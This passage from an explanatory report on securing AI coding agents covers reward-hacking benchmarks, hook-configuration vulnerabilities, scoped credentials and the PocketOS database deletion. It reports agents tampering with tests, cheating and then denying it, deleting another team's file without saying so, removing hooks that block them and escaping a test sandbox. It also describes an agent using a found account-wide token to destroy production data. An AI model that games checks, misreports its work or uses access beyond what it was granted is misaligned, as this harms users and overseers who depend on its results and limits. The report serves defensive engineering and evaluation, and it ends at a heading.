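Still, Kan and colleagues call a sound checker "necessary but not sufficient". An agent that can edit the file can delete a difficult lemma or replace it with an easier one, and Coq will accept the result. Aria's check on the lemma itself prevents this, but it doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Human experts had written the Iris lemmas, and most software has no comparable specification.

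### Why ordinary tests are weaker

A test checks only the inputs that somebody chose, unlike a proof, which holds for every input its statement covers. A function can pass three tests and be wrong on every other input. Tests can also contain mistakes, and in most projects the agent can edit both the tests and the settings that determine which ones run.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents tasks with shortcuts of this kind. The agents can skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with the functions that evaluate their work.

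In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden tests, which an agent cannot read and so cannot write special cases for, improved the detection of cheating only minimally. A language model that judged the code was highly effective in clear cases. The hidden tests may have helped so little because a program with a special case for a single input can pass every hidden test that uses other inputs.

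### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

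In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores build files for developers to reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A validator that measured only free space would have accepted this.

The rates below come from Gray Swan's page and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

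| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The choice of model matters a great deal. But each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a score of 4.1% could mean occasional cheating in many scenarios, or cheating every time in one and almost never in the others. The score also doesn't measure the share of passing work that is bad, because some of the cheating has nothing to do with tests and the scenarios may prompt more cheating than everyday work does. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes them hard for outsiders to examine.

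Users also report cheating outside benchmarks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which a classifier labelled 45 as test tampering and 87 as metric spoofing. Nobody has verified these complaints, and they don't show how often agents cheat, because the number of tasks without a complaint is unknown.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). The institute used another model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the reviewing model may miss some cases.

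### What happens after a check rejects a cheat

Rejecting bad work can keep it out of a project, but other agents may still copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with about 20,000 agent sessions. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited special cases for test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified.

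When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a file of each teammate's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent could still read the cheat in the shared file, almost always labelled "rejected", and see how to pass the faulty test. Of 172 agents, 59 (34%) cheated.

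Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session after a cheat therefore seems sensible, although Vaid didn't test this on agents that a validator had caught.

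The wording of a validator's message may also matter. When 68 agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that had an empty team file and were not told this, 4 cheated. A `Stop` hook with the message "You are finished when `npm test` passes" gives much the same information. A better message would describe the behaviour the test protects and invite the agent to report a test that seems wrong.

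These rates apply to an unusual situation in which an honest agent could never pass. Most working test suites don't have that problem, though a `Stop` hook with a broken test creates it. About 80% of the sessions also used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, though it does cheat elsewhere, at a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios.

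### Keep the tests out of the agent's reach

The simplest protection is to keep the agent from changing the check. `npm test` runs whatever command is in the project's `package.json`, so an agent that can edit that file can change what the check tests. A sandbox can make the acceptance tests, their settings and the hook's script read-only.

Agents also have to write tests for new features. A team can let the agent write those in one folder and keep the tests that decide acceptance in a separate, protected folder or repository. If a protected test seems wrong, the agent can propose a change for a person to make.

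Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. If the code treats one input as a special case, catching it requires either a hidden test with that input and the correct answer or a reviewer who reads the code. The hidden answers also have to be stored where the agent can't reach them. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

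The tests should then run again on a separate machine where the agent has not worked. That machine can fetch the exact commit, add the protected tests, install the packages the project declares and run the suite. This also catches honest mistakes, such as a file the agent forgot to commit or a package installed only on the developer's laptop. The machine still runs code the agent wrote, so it should hold no valuable secrets and have little network access. The `Stop` hook remains useful for quick feedback, but the team no longer uses its result to decide whether to accept the work.

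### Let a separate authority accept the change

Passing tests do not establish who may merge a change into the shared code. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes rules for when test results and reviews count as grounds for a step such as a merge or a release.

A check's result counts only for the exact commit and version of the rules it ran against. If the agent makes even a small edit to `auth.ts` after the tests pass, that pass no longer counts. The rules also limit what each kind of evidence can establish. A unit test cannot show that a person with the right authority approved the change, and a review by a language model cannot show that someone outside the team examined it.

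A pass doesn't cancel an earlier failure of the same test on the same commit, so a team can't clear a commit by rerunning an unreliable test until it passes. The agent can still retry, because each new attempt produces a new commit with its own results.

The agent must not be able to write to the records that define the task, the rules and the required approvals. Immediately before merging, the merge system checks these records again in case the commit or the rules have changed since the approval. It also keeps a receipt with the reasons for its decision.

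To change `auth.ts`, the agent would propose a commit, a separate machine would test it, and the code host would merge it only if that commit had passed the tests and a person had approved it. The agent's credential would not permit merges.

Koch offers this as a design with reference software, not as a proven improvement. The software's tests check whether it follows its own rules in prepared scenarios but don't measure how many bad changes it would keep out of a real project.

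## Who controls the hooks, and can they be turned against the user?

Hooks can be turned against the user, because anyone who can change a hook's configuration or script can run programs on the user's computer. Anthropic warns that command hooks in Claude Code run with the user's full permissions and can read, change or delete any file the user's account can. A hook also inherits the terminal's environment variables, where developers often keep API keys.

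Hooks run regardless of what the model decides, usually without asking the user, so they can run malware as reliably as they enforce a team's rules.

### Where hooks come from

The hook that blocks pushes in the `auth.ts` project is defined in `.claude/settings.json`, a file in the repository. Anyone who can commit can rewrite that file, and colleagues receive the change the next time they pull. Claude Code also accepts hooks from several other places.

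| Where the hook is defined | Who can change it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The user's settings | The user, and any program running as the user | In all the user's projects on that computer |
| The repository's settings | Anyone who can commit | For everyone who works in the repository |
| Local project settings | The user, and any program running as the user | In one project |
| A plugin | The plugin's author | While the plugin is enabled |
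| A skill or subagent file | Whoever can edit the file, which may be in the repository | For the rest of the session (skill), or while the subagent runs |
| Managed settings | The organisation's administrators | Across the organisation |

Codex also loads hooks from the user, the repository, plugins and administrators.

A repository may be able to switch off a user's hooks in Claude Code, though it cannot delete them. The `disableAllHooks` setting follows the usual order of precedence, in which a project's settings override the user's, so a project file that sets it to `true` would disable the user's own push check. The project file cannot disable managed hooks, which administrators set.

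### Hooks that ran before the user agreed

When a developer starts Claude Code in a new folder, it asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer clones a repository to review a proposed change, and when they start Claude Code, a hook from the repository runs before the question appears.

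This happened because Claude Code read the project's settings at startup before asking whether the user trusted the project. Those settings could contain commands. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait to read project configuration until the user accepts the trust dialog.

Security researchers have found several versions of the problem. *Caught in the Hook* (2026) describes three that Donenfeld and Vanunu reported for the security company Check Point. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes others.

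| Report | What a repository could cause | When it happened | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donenfeld and Vanunu, July 2025 | Its hooks ran | After the user accepted an unclear dialog | August 2025 |
| Donenfeld and Vanunu, September 2025 | Its commands for starting MCP servers ran | Before the user answered | September 2025 |
| Donenfeld and Vanunu, October 2025 | Claude Code sent the user's API key to an address the repository chose | Before the user answered | December 2025 |
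| Nizry | Programs named in its Git or Claude Code settings ran, including hooks | Before the user answered | Version 2.0.71, by 16 December 2025 |

In the July case, the user chose "Yes, proceed" in a dialog without knowing that this allowed hooks to run. According to GitLab's advisory *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the dialog did not make clear that this choice let Claude Code execute files without asking again. Anthropic rewrote the warning.

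The official record of the September case is *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) in the US National Vulnerability Database. It covers versions before 1.0.111, in which code from a project could run before the user accepted the trust dialog. GitHub rated the severity 8.7 out of 10. The entry doesn't mention hooks, and Donenfeld and Vanunu link it to the MCP commands.

Nizry's account shows why blocking individual commands was not enough. Claude Code originally ran `git status` before asking about trust, and Git's settings can name other programs for Git to run. Version 2.0.34 stopped running that command early, but version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before asking, and one of them also let Git's settings start another program.

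Related flaws in Claude Code appeared in 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068*, versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used a file in the repository to help decide whether the user already trusted the folder. A malicious repository could pass as trusted and have its hooks run immediately. GitLab lists another flaw in which a repository's settings could put Claude Code in a mode that skipped the trust dialog. Both flaws let the repository influence whether Claude Code asked the user to trust the folder, so a harness has to decide whether to ask without relying on anything in the repository.

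### Trusting a folder

In an interactive session, Claude Code now does not run hooks from any settings file, including the user's own, until the user trusts the folder. Codex loads the user's hooks in an untrusted project, but not the project's. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, Vibe also uses trusted folders to decide whether to load a project's configuration, skills and agent files.

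Folder trust protects a developer who declines to trust a stranger's repository, but it does much less once the developer accepts. Claude Code normally picks up edits to hooks automatically, and Anthropic's hooks documentation describes no new review when they change. If an attacker later takes over a colleague's account and commits a hook, that hook can run on the developer's computer after the next pull.

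Trust in a parent folder can also extend to the folders inside it. A developer who trusts the folder that holds all their projects may therefore never be asked whether to trust a repository they clone there later.

Claude Code's `/hooks` menu lists every configured hook, with the full text of what it runs and the file or plugin that defines it. This helps developers who remember to check the menu after pulling changes.

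### Trusting a hook by its hash

Codex requires the user to review and trust the exact definition of each command hook before it runs, unless an administrator set the hook. Codex stores a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if the definition does. When a pull adds or changes a hook, the new hash doesn't match any the user has trusted, so Codex skips the hook and asks for a review. Hooks from plugins need the same review, even after the user has installed and enabled the plugin.

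However, a hook definition often just names a script. One of OpenAI's examples is a command that runs `.codex/hooks/pre_tool_use_policy.py` from the repository. Changing the code in that file doesn't change the definition. OpenAI's documentation describes a hash of the definition but mentions no check of the script's contents, so it is safer to assume that Codex will run a changed script without a new review.

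One remedy is to put the script's own hash in the definition. On Linux, the hook's `command` could contain this:

```bash
S="$(git rev-parse --show-toplevel)/.codex/hooks/policy.py"
if ! echo "EXPECTED_HASH  $S" | sha256sum --status -c -; then
  echo "policy.py has changed since its last review" >&2
  exit 2
fi
python3 "$S"
```

`EXPECTED_HASH` stands for the SHA-256 hash of the reviewed script. If the script changes, the hashes don't match and the command doesn't run it. If the hook runs before a tool call, the command also blocks that call. Updating the expected hash changes the hook's definition, so Codex prompts for a new review. The check doesn't cover other files that the script loads, so the script should be self-contained.

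Hash-based trust can also temporarily disable hooks that protect the user. If the team tightens its push check by changing the command, Codex skips the changed hook on each developer's computer until that developer reviews it. Pushes go unchecked in the meantime, though Codex warns at startup that hooks need review.

Approval fatigue can weaken this review too, because a definition such as `node setup.js` looks harmless unless the developer opens the script.

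A separate scanner can hash the files directly. *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes one from the small firm Workloft that covers instruction and hook files in 43 repositories. It checks new and changed files for suspicious content, such as commands that download and run a program. The scanner caught all ten malicious files the firm wrote to test it, and on a first run it wrongly flagged 3 of 116 real files.

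Ten examples that the firm made itself are weak evidence that the scanner would catch attacks the firm did not think of. The scanner also accepts whatever is present when it first runs, so a file that was already malicious could become part of the trusted baseline.

### Managed hooks

Administrators, rather than individual users or repositories, control managed hooks. In Claude Code, managed settings override all others, except in a few cases where a stricter value from a lower level still applies, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*. In Codex, managed hooks don't need the user's review, and users cannot disable them from the hook menu. Administrators can also prevent users from turning off the whole hook feature.

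For a rule such as "only people push", a company would set this up as follows:

1. Install the script in a folder that developers' accounts can read but not change.
2. Define the hook in managed settings, with the script's full path.
3. Start a session as an ordinary user, request a push and confirm that the hook blocks it.

The permissions on the script matter as much as the managed setting. Codex does not distribute managed scripts, so the company has to install and update them with its own tools. If a developer's account can write to the script, an agent running under that account can rewrite the rule without changing the managed setting.

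Administrators can also block all hooks from users, projects and ordinary plugins, using `allowManagedHooksOnly` in Claude Code or `allow_managed_hooks_only` in Codex. Claude Code still runs hooks from plugins that administrators force on. Its `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting also restricts some other settings, including the one for a custom status line.

This protects against a malicious hook in a cloned repository, even if the developer trusts the folder. But it disables useful hooks, such as one that runs a project's tests at the end of each turn, unless administrators adopt them. It makes most sense where a central team can maintain the hooks that projects need.

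A less drastic setting, `allowedHttpHookUrls`, limits HTTP hooks, which send events to a web service, to a list of allowed addresses. It doesn't stop command hooks from contacting other addresses.

### Agents that can edit their own hooks

A project's hooks are defined in files, which a coding agent can edit. If a hook stops the agent from pushing code, the agent may remove the hook to finish its task. A prompt injection could also make the agent add a new hook that runs an attacker's program.

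The added hook may have more access than the agent had. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but command hooks run with the user's full permissions. A sandboxed command that can write to a hook file can therefore cause code to run outside the sandbox, including in later sessions. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* lists a past flaw of this type, caused by an unprotected settings file.

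Claude Code treats `.claude` and `.git` as protected paths and normally asks the user before writing to them. It skips those prompts too in `bypassPermissions` mode. Anthropic recommends this mode only in isolated environments, such as containers and virtual machines, and lets administrators disable it.

A team can also add a rule that denies edits to hook files. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that such rules cover Claude Code's editing tools and shell commands it recognises, such as `sed`. They don't cover a Python script that opens the file directly. A sandbox restricts such scripts, but Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write inside the project's folder, where the project's hooks are, so those files need their own read-only rule.

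Codex's hash check gives partial protection. If an agent adds a hook, Codex skips it until the user reviews it. If the agent changes the definition of a hook that blocks pushes, Codex skips the changed hook too, so that hook no longer blocks pushes. Changing the script that a hook runs, rather than the hook's definition, may not trigger a review.

Managed hooks avoid these problems if the agent's account cannot change their scripts. A developer without an administrator can get much of the same protection by running the agent in a container where the hook files and scripts are read-only.

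### Runs with nobody to ask

Claude Code's `-p` option, which runs a single request without an interactive session, and sessions started through Anthropic's SDK treat every folder as trusted, because an automated job cannot wait for somebody to answer a trust dialog. In these modes, hooks in a repository's settings run even if nobody has trusted the folder.

Codex's `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust` flag lets enabled hooks run without a stored record of trust. OpenAI intends it for one-off automation that has already checked the hooks another way. Without the flag, a newly created test machine would skip the project's hooks, including those that protect the project, because nobody has reviewed them on that machine.

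Skipping the review is reasonable when the job uses a known commit whose hooks and scripts somebody has already reviewed, and runs on a disposable machine that holds few secrets. A nightly job that updates documentation from the team's own protected branch could meet these conditions.

Loading agent configuration from a proposed change is a bad idea when an agent reviews changes from strangers, because the change may contain a hook that would run before anyone has read it. It is safer to load the configuration from the main branch and treat the proposed change only as text to review.

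For running `claude -p` on somebody else's repository, Anthropic suggests reading the files in its `.claude` folder first, starting in the stripped-down `--bare` mode, or turning hooks off for that run with `--settings '{"disableAllHooks": true}'`. Putting the same line in the user's settings is less reliable because the repository's settings can override it. Turning hooks off also disables the user's own protective hooks, but managed hooks still run.

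### Poisoned repositories in 2026

In June 2026, a worm called Miasma, malware that copies itself to new places, spread by planting hooks in repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a commit that was labelled as a dependency update but changed no dependencies. The commit added a malicious program and configured several developer tools to run it.

The program searched for credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, and used stolen tokens to spread. SafeDep found that the same commit had been added to five of one maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds, which points to an automated script. The company could not confirm how the attacker first got in.

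A GitHub search found 123 repositories with the planted hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. One was Microsoft's `durabletask`, which the attacker accessed with a contributor's stolen token. The true number of repositories is probably higher, because GitHub's search covers only default branches. The count doesn't show how many developers ran the malware.

A week later, Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, reported a newer variant that committed agent configuration to every repository a victim could push to. Fogel writes that the campaign reached 73 Microsoft repositories. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* reports instead that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in an automated sweep after a malicious commit on 5 June. The sweep was a precaution, so it doesn't prove that all 73 were infected.

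SafeDep writes that opening an affected repository in Claude Code was enough to run the malware. If a developer had just cloned the repository, an updated version of Claude Code should have shown the trust dialog first. Those most at risk were anyone running `claude -p` on the repository and developers who had already trusted the folder, including the project's own contributors.

Controls on hooks would have stopped only part of this attack. The commit used five ways to start the same program:

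| What the commit planted | What started the malware | Would allowing only managed hooks in Claude Code stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude Code hook | Starting a session | Yes |
| A Gemini CLI hook | Starting a session | No, it is a different product |
| A Cursor rule | The model following a written instruction | No |
| A VS Code task | Opening the folder in the editor | No |
| A changed test script | Running `npm test` | No |

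The last row matters for the `auth.ts` task because that task begins with `npm test`. An agent working on an infected copy would have started the malware by running that command, even with every hook switched off. A sandbox that kept credentials out of reach would have limited the damage.

Attackers also target the user's own settings. Tenable, another security company, reports that Miasma and a related worm search a developer's home folder for agent settings files. Cleaning up a repository may therefore leave a malicious hook elsewhere on the computer.

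SafeDep advises reviewers to treat unexpected files in `.claude`, `.gemini`, `.cursor` and `.vscode` as possible signs of an attack. A team can require a named person to approve changes to those folders, to `package.json` and to any script that a hook calls. But in the maintainer's repositories the malicious commits went straight to the main branch, so a review rule helps only if the code host enforces it for every push. The worm's potential spread from one victim also depended on how many repositories the stolen token could change.

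## How do scoped credentials limit what an agent can do?

An outside service refuses any request that the agent's credential doesn't cover. But if the agent can also reach a broader credential, it has that credential's access too.

A coding agent usually depends on several credentials. One lets a person or a script start the agent, and others let the agent push to a repository, deploy to a cloud account or change a database. Suppose a team's script runs Codex every night on the repository that contains `auth.ts` to fix any failing tests and push the fixes. The script needs an OpenAI credential to start Codex, and Codex needs a GitHub token to push. If the team replaces the OpenAI credential with one that expires tomorrow, Codex can still push to the same repositories tonight because its GitHub token hasn't changed.

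### What a Codex access token controls

On 5 May 2026 OpenAI introduced Codex access tokens, which let automated jobs start Codex without a browser sign-in. Before that, teams used API keys or copied login credentials from a browser session onto the machines that ran their jobs, according to *Codex Access Tokens* (Vaughan, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *Access tokens*, the tokens are available in ChatGPT Business and Enterprise workspaces. Each token represents the user who created it. A run started with the token uses that person's Codex access and appears in the workspace's governance data.

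Administrators can let all members or only certain groups create tokens, and this permission is separate from permission to use Codex. Administrators can list and revoke every token in the workspace, while other members can list and revoke only their own. Nobody can create a token that acts as another user.

The creator chooses when the token expires, with a minimum lifetime of one day. OpenAI recommends a limit such as 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, but it also offers tokens that never expire. A later version of *Access tokens* adds a setting that caps the lifetime members can choose. The cap applies only to new tokens, so an administrator who sets it to 30 days still has to find and revoke any older tokens that never expire.

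To rotate a token, the team creates a replacement, updates the job, tests it and then revokes the old token, so the nightly job keeps running. If the old token has leaked, revoking it first and accepting a failed run is safer. OpenAI promises only that a revoked or expired token cannot start new runs, so the team should separately stop any run already in progress.

OpenAI lists five risks:

- Anyone who obtains the token can start Codex as its creator.
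- Public or shared machines can expose it to outsiders, as can jobs that run on proposed changes from strangers.
- If unrelated teams share one person's token, it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for a run.
- A long-lived token may keep working after the job it was made for has changed.
- A team may choose the wrong kind of credential, because these tokens are for running Codex and not for general calls to OpenAI's API.

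If a job logs in with the token, it stores a credential on the machine. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, Codex keeps login details in the operating system's credential store or in a plain-text file, `~/.codex/auth.json`. The job can instead put the token in an environment variable, which leaves no login file behind, but a test could then print the token unless the harness removes it from the environment before the test runs.

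The nightly job's access token lets its holder run Codex with the access of the employee who created it. It doesn't restrict which repository Codex works on, which commands Codex runs or which other logins Codex finds on the machine. Someone who stole the token could run Codex as that employee on their own computer, but to push to the team's repository they would still need the GitHub token, which works without Codex.

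An API key also lets a script start Codex and leaves those things open. The two differ mainly in whose account and rules apply.

| | Codex access token | OpenAI API key |
|---|---|---|
| Account behind the run | The workspace user who created the token | The API organisation |
| Cost | Uses the workspace user's Codex access | Standard API rates |
| Data rules | The ChatGPT workspace's settings | The API organisation's settings |
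| Other uses | None outside Codex | General API calls |

OpenAI recommends API keys for automation wherever they work. It suggests access tokens for jobs that need the workspace's own controls or Codex access.

### Tokens for GitHub

The nightly job's GitHub token determines where the job can push. A developer could create a fine-grained personal access token for it, as GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains. The developer picks one user or organisation, selects some of its repositories, and sets permissions for each type of resource. To push a fix and open a pull request, which proposes the fix for review, the job needs a token with write access to the repository's contents and to pull requests.

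An organisation can require an administrator to approve such tokens. Until approval, a token can read only public resources. The organisation can also set a maximum lifetime, without which a developer may create a token that never expires.

GitHub's older "classic" tokens are much broader, covering the developer's personal repositories and every repository they can access in their organisations. Some work still requires a classic token because fine-grained tokens don't support it, such as contributing to a public repository where the developer isn't a member, or to an organisation's repository where they are an outside collaborator. Open-source contributors in that position can let the agent prepare the commit and then push it themselves, so the agent never needs the classic token.

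Teams with many automated jobs can use a GitHub App, a program with its own identity on GitHub that an organisation installs on chosen repositories. For each job, the app requests an installation token, which expires after one hour. The request can name up to 500 repositories and list the permissions the job needs. If it omits both, the job gets every permission the app has on every repository in the installation.

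The app authenticates with a private key. An agent that can read this key can request a new token with all of the app's permissions whenever the last one expires, so the one-hour limit is effective only if the agent cannot read the key.

### Temporary credentials without a stored secret

With workload identity federation, an automated job can get a temporary credential by proving which job it is, so nobody has to store a key for it. For a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, it works like this:

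1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement that includes facts such as the repository and branch.
2. The job sends this statement to the service it wants to use.
3. The service checks GitHub's signature and compares the facts with a rule that an administrator wrote earlier.
4. If they match, the service returns a credential that expires soon.

GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes this exchange for cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* explains that the OpenAI API accepts the same kind of statement. OpenAI also offers the method in beta for Codex, according to its *Manage Codex workload identity with the Admin API*. The method can replace a stored access token there, but the resulting credential still only starts Codex.

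A Codex rule might require these facts, in a format from OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*:

```json
{
  "repository": "example-company/payments",
  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "environment": "production"
}
```

All three have to match, so a job on another branch gets no credential. A matching job acts as the one user or service account (an account for a program) the administrator named in the rule. OpenAI warns against rules that accept every repository in an organisation, because anyone who can run a job in even the least important repository could then get the credential.

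The administrator can set the credential's lifetime from 60 seconds to an hour, and OpenAI suggests starting with ten minutes. If the administrator later tightens the rule, credentials OpenAI has already issued can keep their old rights until they expire. Disabling the rule revokes them, so that is the better response in an emergency.

The exchange identifies the job but not which program in the job made the request. If an agent runs in a job that is allowed to deploy to production, a command the agent starts may be able to request the production credential. A team can avoid this by running the agent and the deployment in separate jobs, with a rule that gives the credential only to the deployment job.

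### Effective permission

What an agent can do with a credential also depends on the rights of the account behind it and on the service's own rules. In set notation:

effective permission = token's scope ∩ owner's rights ∩ what the service's policy allows

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action has to be in all three sets. GitHub gives the example of a token that an app uses on behalf of a user. If the app can access repositories A and B, and the user can access B and C, the token can access only B. If the app can write to B but the user can only read it, the token can only read it.

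AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes a case that involves all three sets. A program takes on a role, which is a set of permissions, and receives temporary credentials for a session. Whoever requests the session can attach a session policy that narrows the role's permissions. The storage area the program needs to access, called a bucket, can also have its own policy.

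| Action on the bucket | Role (the owner's rights) | Session policy (the token's scope) | Bucket policy (the service's policy) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List objects | Allows | Allows | No objection | Allowed |
| Read or write objects | Allows | Allows | No objection | Allowed |
| Delete objects | Allows | Leaves out | Denies | Refused |

Either the session policy or the bucket policy alone would have prevented deletion. If someone forgets to attach the session policy, the bucket policy still denies deletion, because an explicit denial in AWS overrides any permission.

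In AWS, the "owner" in the formula is the role, not the person using it. Once the session starts, AWS ignores the caller's own permissions. A junior developer who cannot delete anything under their own permissions can therefore start an agent that deletes a great deal, if they may take on a role that allows it. Teams need to check who may use each role as well as what each person may do.

### What a narrow token still allows

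One way to compare two tokens is to count the resource-action pairs each one grants, where a pair is one permission on one repository. The numbers here are invented.

| | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 40 | 1 |
| Permissions on each | 5 | 2 |
| Resource-action pairs | 40 × 5 = 200 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Lifetime | 90 days (2,160 hours) | 1 hour |

These are upper limits, because the owner's rights and the service's policy may remove some pairs. If the broad token's owner can access only 25 of the 40 repositories, the token allows 125 pairs.

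The narrow token allows a hundredth as many pairs and lasts less than a two-thousandth as long. Some pairs matter far more than others, though, so the possible harm doesn't fall in proportion. Suppose the two permissions are write access to contents and to pull requests in the `auth.ts` repository. An agent with this token can delete a colleague's branch or push a change that lets anyone log in without a password. Write access includes read access, so the agent can also copy the private code and its history, including any old secrets, to any destination its network rules allow.

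A push can also have effects outside the token's scope. In many projects, a push to the main branch starts a job that deploys the new code with the job's own, more powerful credentials. The agent's code then reaches production even though the agent's token gives no access to it. GitHub requires a separate permission to edit workflow files, which define these jobs. Without it, the agent cannot rewrite the deployment job, but it can still change the code and scripts that the job runs. GitHub's template for a token that updates code and opens pull requests includes this permission, with a note to remove it if it isn't needed.

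The service's policy can close much of this gap. If GitHub accepts changes to the main branch only through a pull request that a person has approved, the agent can propose a bad change but cannot deploy it alone. The agent's token should belong to an account that cannot bypass the rule, because a token carries its owner's rights.

A short token lifetime mostly protects against people who find the token later. Truffle Security found that leaked keys often keep working for years, whereas a one-hour token is useless after an hour. Expiry does much less to limit an agent already using the token, because the agent can make thousands of requests in an hour.

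### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds while working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies, and it kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account.

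The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. It needed an API token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, and Railway deleted the production database and its volume backups.

When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, though Crane presents this one as a confession.

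The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, Abdelwahab writes in the company's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens already existed. A Railway token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could cover a single environment. Users could also grant outside apps more detailed permissions. PocketOS's token covered the whole account,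 and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious.

Abdelwahab's list contradicts Crane on environments and resources but not on operations. The workspace and project tokens on it limit where a token works, and nothing in their description limits what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to change domains in production, even the narrowest of these tokens might still have been able to delete the production database. Several other limits would have worked better:

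| Limit | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A token for the staging environment only | Probably, but it could not have changed production domains |
| A token for the production environment only | Probably not |
| A token for domain changes only | Yes |
| A token that expired soon after the domain work | Yes, if it had expired before the agent found it |
| Keeping the token where the agent could not read it | Yes, unless another broad token was within reach |
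| Confirmation by a person outside the agent's session | Yes, if the person noticed what they were confirming |
| A delay before deletion takes effect | No, but PocketOS could have undone it |

A token limited to domain changes is the best match for the job, because it would have worked in production but couldn't have deleted anything. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

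Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which workspaces and projects the agent can access, and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent connected this way can still misuse a permitted tool, and if an old account token is still on the disk, it can bypass the MCP server and call the API directly. Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

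Narrowing the credential that PocketOS meant the agent to use would not have helped, because the agent went looking for another. A single credential allows only what all of its limits permit, but an agent can do whatever any credential within its reach allows. If a developer gives an agent the narrow token from the earlier example but leaves the broad one in a forgotten file, the agent has at least 200 pairs available. So before relying on a scoped token, a team has to find the other credentials on the machine and remove them or block the agent's access to them.

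### A flaw that exposed GitHub tokens in Codex

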